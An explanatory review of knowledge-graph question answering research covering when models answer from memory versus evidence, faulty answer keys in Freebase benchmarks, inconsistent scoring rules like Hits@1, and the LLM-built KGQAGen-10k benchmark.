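Generate-on-Graph openly uses the model's memory by letting it write triples that the graph lacks. Researchers made the gaps by deleting known triples, so they can check what the model writes against the originals. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* reports such a check for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It also tests TGComplete, a more cautious method that searches Wikipedia articles for the missing fact and adds a triple only if a passage supports it. Each question set has 300 questions, with 40% of the crucial triples deleted.

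| Question set | Where the triples come from | Triples added | Match a deleted triple | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex WebQuestions | Memory | 507 | 2.6% | 39.3% |
| Complex WebQuestions | Wikipedia | 158 | 15.2% | 38.3% |
| WebQuestionsSP | Memory | 370 | 13.5% | 64.0% |
| WebQuestionsSP | Wikipedia | 257 | 21.4% | 68.3% |

On Complex WebQuestions, only about 13 of the 507 triples the model produced from memory matched a deleted triple. The actual share of correct triples is probably higher, because the head, relation and tail all had to match, so a true fact expressed with a different relation counted as wrong.

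The same check for supporting passages removed 453 of the 507 triples added from memory, but accuracy fell only from 39.3% to 38.7% because most answers did not depend on those triples.

The study also checked whether any path in the graph led to each right answer that Generate-on-Graph gave. On Complex WebQuestions, 66% of these answers were reachable through triples originally in the graph, and 3% only through an added triple without a supporting passage. The remaining 31% were unreachable even with all the added triples, so the model must have produced them directly. On WebQuestionsSP, 15% were unreachable. Memory may have played a larger role than these figures show, because the model may also have remembered some of the reachable answers.

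Surprisingly, between 76% and 96% of the correct triples, depending on the method and question set, had no supporting passage in the 6,040 Wikipedia articles searched. Some of the apparent support was accidental. For example, the names "English" and "Cyprus" occur together in a passage about James II of Cyprus, which doesn't support the claim that people speak English there. Many facts in Freebase, such as those that pass through its intermediate nodes, rarely appear in one sentence or passage.

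A missing passage is therefore poor evidence that a triple is false. In the one setting where the study gives both figures, 96% of the correct triples from memory lacked a supporting passage, and so did 96% of the incorrect ones. If that holds more widely, the Wikipedia method is more precise mainly because it takes its candidates from text, and less because it checks them afterwards.

The search counted only single passages, so it missed facts spread over several articles or listed in a table. Larger models would also recall more triples correctly, and the study did not test the strongest ones.

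### When memory is a fault and when it helps

Answering from the model's memory is a problem when someone has to check the answer. A doctor who asks which diseases are linked to a drug's targets needs the path through the protein, and a correct disease name is of little use without it. In the provenance study, two people tried to verify answers from 120 cards without knowing which method had produced them. They succeeded for about 7% of the answers from the Wikipedia method and 5% of those from Generate-on-Graph. Better evidence for single triples did not make the final answers much easier to check.

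Answering from memory is also a fault if the data is private or has changed. A company's staff graph contains facts that are in no model's training data, so anything the model remembers about someone with the same name as an employee is likely to be wrong for that employee. In a public graph, an editor may have corrected a fact since the model was trained.

To test whether a model answers from the evidence or from memory, researchers edit the evidence. Suppose the prompt states that Marie Curie was born in Lyon. A model that still answers "Warsaw", her real birthplace, is following its memory instead of the prompt. *FIDES* (2026) uses such edits because they leave the rest of the retrieved passage unchanged, so a wrong answer can't be due to poor retrieval. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 edited examples for training models to follow the evidence they are given.

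*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses a harder test, which changes one fact in a two-hop question and requires the model to recall the other. To answer which country Curie would have been born in if her birthplace were Lyon, the model has to ignore that she was born in Warsaw but recall that Lyon is in France.

This example also shows why a system shouldn't suppress everything the model knows. Gu and colleagues distinguish facts about named entities from general knowledge, such as that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Inference depends on that general knowledge. Replacing entity names with numbers leaves it intact, because the relations keep their names.

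*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tried to remove only the facts about entities, by training a model on text with the entities anonymised. Accuracy on questions without evidence fell from 34.1% to 2.9%, but accuracy rose from 43.1% to 48.1% on factual questions and from 55.6% to 60.8% on commonsense questions. Hiding random words at the same rate brought almost none of these gains, so the model seems to have learned to use the evidence better because it could no longer rely on remembered names.

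Memory often helps with public facts that rarely change. It can fill gaps in the graph and expose errors in it. A model that always follows its evidence will repeat that Mudikandam has 9.2 quintillion inhabitants, while one that also uses its memory of the world's approximate population could identify the figure as doubtful. Rejecting everything without a source also discards correct facts. Of the triples that the Wikipedia method rejected, 24% on Complex WebQuestions and 50% on WebQuestionsSP were correct.

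A system can use the model's memory and still let people check its answers if it records where each triple came from. The Wikipedia method saves the source passages for every triple it adds. A system that also accepted triples from memory could mark them as unsourced, so that a doctor could ignore them even if someone answering a film quiz would accept them.

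## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Hiding names or asking about recent events can show whether a system relies on memory. Neither method corrects for wrong answer keys or for scoring rules that give credit for wrong answers, and both problems are common in this field.

Annotators checked a sample of the answers supplied with the two most widely used question sets and judged only about half of them correct. Papers also use the same name for several different scoring rules. Scores can still show large differences between systems if one group runs them all under the same rule, but a lead of a few points, or a comparison of figures from different papers, is weak evidence that one system is better.

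### Two question sets built on Freebase

The two sets are WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted about 30 KG-RAG papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested on one or both.

WebQuestionsSP is based on WebQuestions, a dataset from 2013. WebQuestions took its questions from Google's search suggestions, so they resemble what people really type, and its answers came from paid crowd workers. For WebQuestionsSP, in 2016, annotators used an interface that led them through choosing the entity, the relation and any conditions for each question. Their choices produced a SPARQL query over Freebase, and the query's result became the answer key. The set has 4,737 questions, including 1,639 for testing.

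Complex WebQuestions followed in 2018 and has 34,689 questions, 3,531 of them for testing. A program added conditions, comparisons or superlatives to WebQuestionsSP queries and wrote a clumsy question for each new query, which crowd workers then rephrased. The results are sometimes garbled. One test question asks which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", and the listed answer is Brad Pitt. Angelina Jolie wrote *Notes from My Travels*, so the original question was presumably about her husband, and a description of her later replaced her name. Mistakes in WebQuestionsSP queries can also carry over into the questions built from them.

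Complex WebQuestions is harder than WebQuestionsSP. *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the test questions in WebQuestionsSP need one hop, and all but five of the rest need two. In Complex WebQuestions, 24% need one hop, 53% need two and 23% need three or more. Two thirds of its questions also have at least one extra condition, compared with 29% in WebQuestionsSP.

### Checking the answer keys by hand

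Zhang and colleagues sampled more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets and checked the answers supplied with them. They judged 52% of the answers correct in WebQuestionsSP, 49.3% in Complex WebQuestions, and 57% on average across all the sets.

The samples were small. If the true share of correct answers is p and the sample has n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

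For WebQuestionsSP, with p = 0.52 and n = 100, the margin is 0.098, or about 10 points, so the true share is probably between 42% and 62%. The table gives the margins for five of the sets.

| Question set | Questions checked | Judged correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 100 | 52% | 10 points |
| Complex WebQuestions | 300 | 49% | 6 points |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 67% | 12 points |
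| GrailQA | 60 | 30% | 12 points |
| MetaQA (films) | 60 | 20% | 10 points |

With 60 questions per set, the ranking of the sets in the middle is mostly noise. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 52% and the roughly 95% accuracy an answer key should have.

The published figures also contain some small errors. The rates for the individual sets average 56%, not 57%. MetaQA's rate is 20% in the table but 25% in the text. The 98.67% rate for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, is impossible with a sample of 60. None of these errors changes the overall conclusion.

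These four examples show the kinds of fault that Zhang and colleagues found:

- A wrong answer: to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", the key in WebQuestionsSP is 2005, which is a year.
- An outdated answer: to "Who is the president of Peru now?", the key is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- An incomplete answer: for the animals that support the British coat of arms, the key in another set, GraphQuestions, lists the lion but not the unicorn.
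- An ambiguous question: "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could be about a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a neighbour in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* or one of several athletes.

Two experienced annotators judged every question independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before discussion, which matters because judging whether a question is ambiguous is partly subjective. At least one of their corrections to the answer key is also incomplete. For the question of when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, the key gives 1984, the year of his debut. Zhang and colleagues correct this to 1995, but Jordan retired and returned again in 2001.

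The headline figure also combines outdated answers with answers that are wrong on any reading. A system that searches a 2015 copy of Freebase should answer that the president of Peru is Humala, because that is what the graph contains. An outdated answer key therefore does little harm to a test of whether a system can find its way through a graph. It is a more serious fault when the key gives the year 2005 as a place where someone played tennis. Zhang and colleagues do not publish separate rates for the two kinds of fault.

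### One answer, several scores

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on how a program compares the system's answer with it. Suppose the question is which countries Marie Curie was a citizen of, and the key lists Poland, Russia and France. A system replies "Germany, Poland, French Republic". These are the scores this one reply would get under six rules:

| Rule | What the program checks | Score |
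|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole answer | Is the list the same as the key? | 0 |
| Hits@1, as papers describe it | Is the first answer in the key? | 0 |
| Substring match | Does any answer from the key occur anywhere in the reply? | 100 |
| Set overlap | Does at least one listed answer equal one in the key? | 100 |
| F1 with exact names | How far do the two lists overlap? | 33 |
| F1 with equivalent names | The same, with "French Republic" accepted as France | 67 |

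If names must match exactly, only one of the three answers given is correct, out of three possible correct answers, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. Accepting "French Republic" as correct raises all three scores to 2/3.

The name "Hits@1" causes the most trouble. It comes from ranking tasks, where it means that the top-ranked candidate is right, but language models usually write a sentence or an unranked list. Zhou and colleagues compared the papers on Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever with their published code. All three papers describe Hits@1 as a ranking measure, but none of the programs ranks the answers. The code for Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG counts a question as correct if any answer from the key appears anywhere in the generated text.

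Under substring matching, a reply of "not Barack Obama" is marked correct when the key is Barack Obama. Zhou and colleagues also found that "accuracy" means exact match in some studies and substring match in others. They call the set-overlap measure Hits@Any so that the name no longer suggests a ranking.

Yuan and colleagues found still more variety in four systems:

- ChatKBQA, which writes queries, gets credit if any result of its first working query is in the key.
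- MemQ, which also builds queries, gets credit only if the first result is in the key. But the database returns results in an order that has nothing to do with how good they are, so a correct query with one wrong extra result could pass or fail by chance.
- Reasoning on Graphs and Graph-constrained Reasoning both get credit for any overlap with the key. One paper calls this "Hits@1" and the other calls it "Hit".

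Zhou and colleagues describe Reasoning on Graphs differently, reporting that its code searches the whole generated text. The two rules usually give the same result when a system writes a clean list of answers, but not when it writes "not Barack Obama".

To compare systems fairly, Yuan and colleagues scored them all by F1 and by set overlap, which they still called Hits@1. They reran every system that had public code, using the same copy of Freebase. Their own system, RouterKGQA, uses a small trained model to write a path with conditions and a larger model to repair the path if it leads nowhere.

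| System | WebQuestionsSP, overlap | WebQuestionsSP, F1 | Complex WebQuestions, overlap | Complex WebQuestions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 86.2 | 70.2 | 61.7 | 55.0 |
| ChatKBQA | 86.3 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| GNN-RAG | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.5 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 91.7 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.9 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.2 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 83.8 |

On WebQuestionsSP, Reasoning on Graphs and ChatKBQA tie on overlap but differ by 12 points on F1. The bottom three systems in the table are within a point of each other on overlap, but their F1 scores differ by up to 13 points. Overlap doesn't penalize wrong or missing answers in a list, so it hides most of the difference between these systems.

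Tables that copy numbers from several papers are even less reliable. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) uses a strict definition of Hits@1, counting a question as correct only if the top answer matches the key, but compares its results with figures labelled "Hits@1" for other systems, which run on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. It lists GNN-RAG at 85.7 on WebQuestionsSP, while Yuan and colleagues list it at 90.7, perhaps because the two papers used different versions of the system.

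Papers don't always use the same test questions either. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses a common preprocessed version of WebQuestionsSP with 1,628 test questions instead of 1,639, and *OpCredit* (2026) leaves out questions in Complex WebQuestions that have no answer in the key. Leaving out eleven questions can change a WebQuestionsSP score by up to 0.7 points, more than the gap between the two best overlap scores on that benchmark in the table above.

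Strict matching has the opposite fault of rejecting correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key. When asked what the Australian dollar is called, a system that replies "Australian dollar" is marked wrong because the key says "AUD". Zhang and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o mini judge every answer that fails the exact comparison. On FreebaseQA, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.4% to 95.7%. The judge can only add points, so any wrong answer it accepts inflates the score.

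### How a flawed key changes a ranking

A wrong key does more than lower every score by the same amount. Let c be the share of questions with a sound key, s a system's success rate on those questions, and f the rate at which it gives the "expected" answer to the others. Then

score = c × s + (1 − c) × f

In the sample from WebQuestionsSP, c = 0.52. A careful system that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and matches only 10% of the faulty keys would score 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1, or about 52%. A second system might answer only 80% of the sound questions correctly but match 70% of the faulty keys, because it learned the annotators' habits by training on the same set. It would score about 75%, more than 23 points higher, although it is worse on the sound questions.

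The published results suggest that something like this happens. RouterKGQA has an average F1 of 86.4 on WebQuestionsSP. Even if it scored 100 on every question with a sound key, it would have to average about 72 on the questions with faulty keys. If 62% of the keys are sound, which is the top of the margin of error, it would still have to average about 64 on the rest.

The results on KQA Pro are similar. *GraphQ IR* (2022) describes a system that translates questions into graph queries through an intermediate language. The system made 979 errors on 11,797 test questions, so about 92% of its answers matched the key. Zhang and colleagues judged only 67% of their KQA Pro sample correct. Unless that sample was badly unrepresentative, at least 13 of the system's 92 points, and probably 25 or more, came from questions with some fault. *GraphQ IR* also reports that 28 of 100 errors examined were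 judged to be due to the annotation. Because this check covered only errors, it could not find faulty annotations among the answers marked correct.

Some of these points are deserved. A system that reads an old graph correctly earns them when the key is merely outdated, and a system that names both the lion and the unicorn still has an F1 of 67 when the key lists only the lion. The figures don't show how many of the points come from reading the graph and how many from learning the annotators' mistakes. Correcting the keys for a few hundred questions and rescoring all the systems would show this. Zhang and colleagues corrected individual examples but did not rescore any system on WebQuestionsSP or Complex WebQuestions.

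Training can also raise scores more directly, through overlap between benchmarks. Complex WebQuestions was built from WebQuestionsSP, so a training question in one set may contain a test question from the other. *OpCredit*, which trains one model on both, removes every training question that shares a source question with a test item. It also removes questions with no answer or starting entity, and the two filters together cut the pool by roughly a tenth. A model trained on both sets without the first filter is exposed to some test questions during training.

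### KGQAGen-10k: questions with a query attached

Orogat and colleagues warned in 2021 that graphs keep changing while benchmarks stand still, and that nobody can update a key automatically if the benchmark doesn't include queries. Zhang and colleagues took account of this in building KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions on Wikidata. Each question comes with the query that produces its answer. They built it as follows:

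1. A program picks a starting entity from Wikipedia's list of "vital articles" and samples about 15 of its neighbours in the graph.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these triples can support a question with at least two hops. If not, it names entities to explore, and the program adds some of their neighbours.
3. When there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the triples that prove them and a SPARQL query.
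4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the result doesn't match the answers, GPT-4o mini revises the query, up to three times. The program discards the question if that fails.

The last step removed about 30% of the 15,451 questions. Zhang and colleagues then checked 300 of the remaining questions the same way they had checked the older sets and judged 289 (96.3%) correct, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

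This is a great improvement, although the same group made the set and judged it. The query check is also weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that the query result must equal the answer set, but in their error analysis they write that any overlap was enough. GPT-4.1 also wrote the question, the answers and the query, so the query can match the answers without matching the question. One question asks for the artist behind a work on the transit of Mercury, and the key gives the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of the painter, Giacomo Balla. Another asks which type of place has the same meaning as the English word "city", and the answer is "city".

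The table shows how models from 2023 to 2025 scored on the 1,079 test questions. Both columns give F1, the first based on exact name matches and the second on GPT-4o mini's judgments. "Given the evidence" means that the prompt contained the triples that prove the answer.

| System | Exact | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) alone | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, with Llama 2 | 17.8 | 24.3 |
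| GPT-4o alone | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning, with GPT-4o | 49.3 | 58.9 |
| Think-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 50.4 | 60.7 |
| Plan-on-Graph, with GPT-4o | 51.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2, given the evidence | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o, given the evidence | 84.1 | 86.8 |

Searching the graph raised GPT-4o's score by only 4 to 6 points, while having the right triples raised it by 32. Llama 2 with the right triples did better than any of the larger models without them. So most of the loss occurs in the search, as Zhou and colleagues also found on BRINK.

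### The same set a year later

By 2026 the set had become much easier. Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *UltRAG*, report that GPT-5 alone has an F1 of 65.3 under exact matching, higher than any graph system in the table above scores even with the lenient judge. They left WebQuestionsSP and Complex WebQuestions out of their main tests because of the error rates that Zhang and colleagues found.

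In their own system, UltRAG, GPT-5 writes a query in a simplified language. A neural network then executes it and gives every entity a probability of being an answer, so a missing triple lowers an entity's probability without ruling it out. GPT-5 chooses the final answers from the 50 most probable entities. The table gives F1 on KGQAGen-10k, with GPT-5 as the language model in every system. SubgraphRAG trains a small network to pick out triples, 200 in this comparison.

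| System | Starting entities given | Only the question given |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-RAG | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| UltRAG | 87.6 | 80.6 |

Unlike the other three systems, UltRAG needed no training on these questions. When only the question is given, it leads Reasoning on Graphs by 1.4 points, too small a gap to mean much on a test of this size. All four systems beat GPT-5 alone, three of them by 8 to 15 points, so using a graph still helps on this set.

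The two studies also show that a score alone is a poor measure of a system. Reasoning on Graphs has an F1 of 18 in the first and 79 to 83 in the second. Most of that gap must come from replacing Llama 2 with GPT-5, but the second study also cut the graph down to at most 30,000 entities around the starting points. Even GPT-4.1 with no graph scored 48.0 in the first study and 53.9 in the second, presumably because the studies used different prompts and rules for matching names.

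### What a language model's questions may favour

A language model wrote every question in KGQAGen-10k, which could bias the results in several ways, although nobody has measured most of them.

Many of the questions may need fewer hops than they seem to. One example question in the instructions for GPT-4.1 asks which nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize also founded the International Volapük Academy. The triples list only one founder, Johann Martin Schleyer, so a single hop from the academy gives the answer and the prize condition is unnecessary. Another example describes a journal by its publisher, its editor and the journal it replaced, but the replaced journal is enough to identify it. GPT-4.1 probably imitated this pattern in the questions it wrote. A program could test for it by deleting one condition at a time from each query and checking whether the result changes.

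The questions' wording may also make them unusually easy for some systems. GPT-4.1 wrote each question while looking at the triples, so the phrasing tends to follow the names of Wikidata's relations. This helps any system that matches questions to those names. People typing into a search box don't phrase their questions this way. The questions are long, too. About 61% have 16 to 30 words, and only 7.5% are short.

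The last step keeps only questions for which a language model wrote a working query, which could favour systems that write queries. The model being tested has probably also read a good deal about many of the starting entities, because they come from a list of important articles and the questions are concentrated in the arts (42%) and astronomy (17%). GPT-5 alone scored 65.3 on this benchmark but only 44.2 on GTSQA, another recent set with checked answers.

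The judge is an OpenAI model, but it does not seem to favour the phrasing of other OpenAI models. Its judgements raised F1 by 9.0 points for GPT-4o, 9.7 for GPT-4.1 and 9.5 for DeepSeek's chat model.
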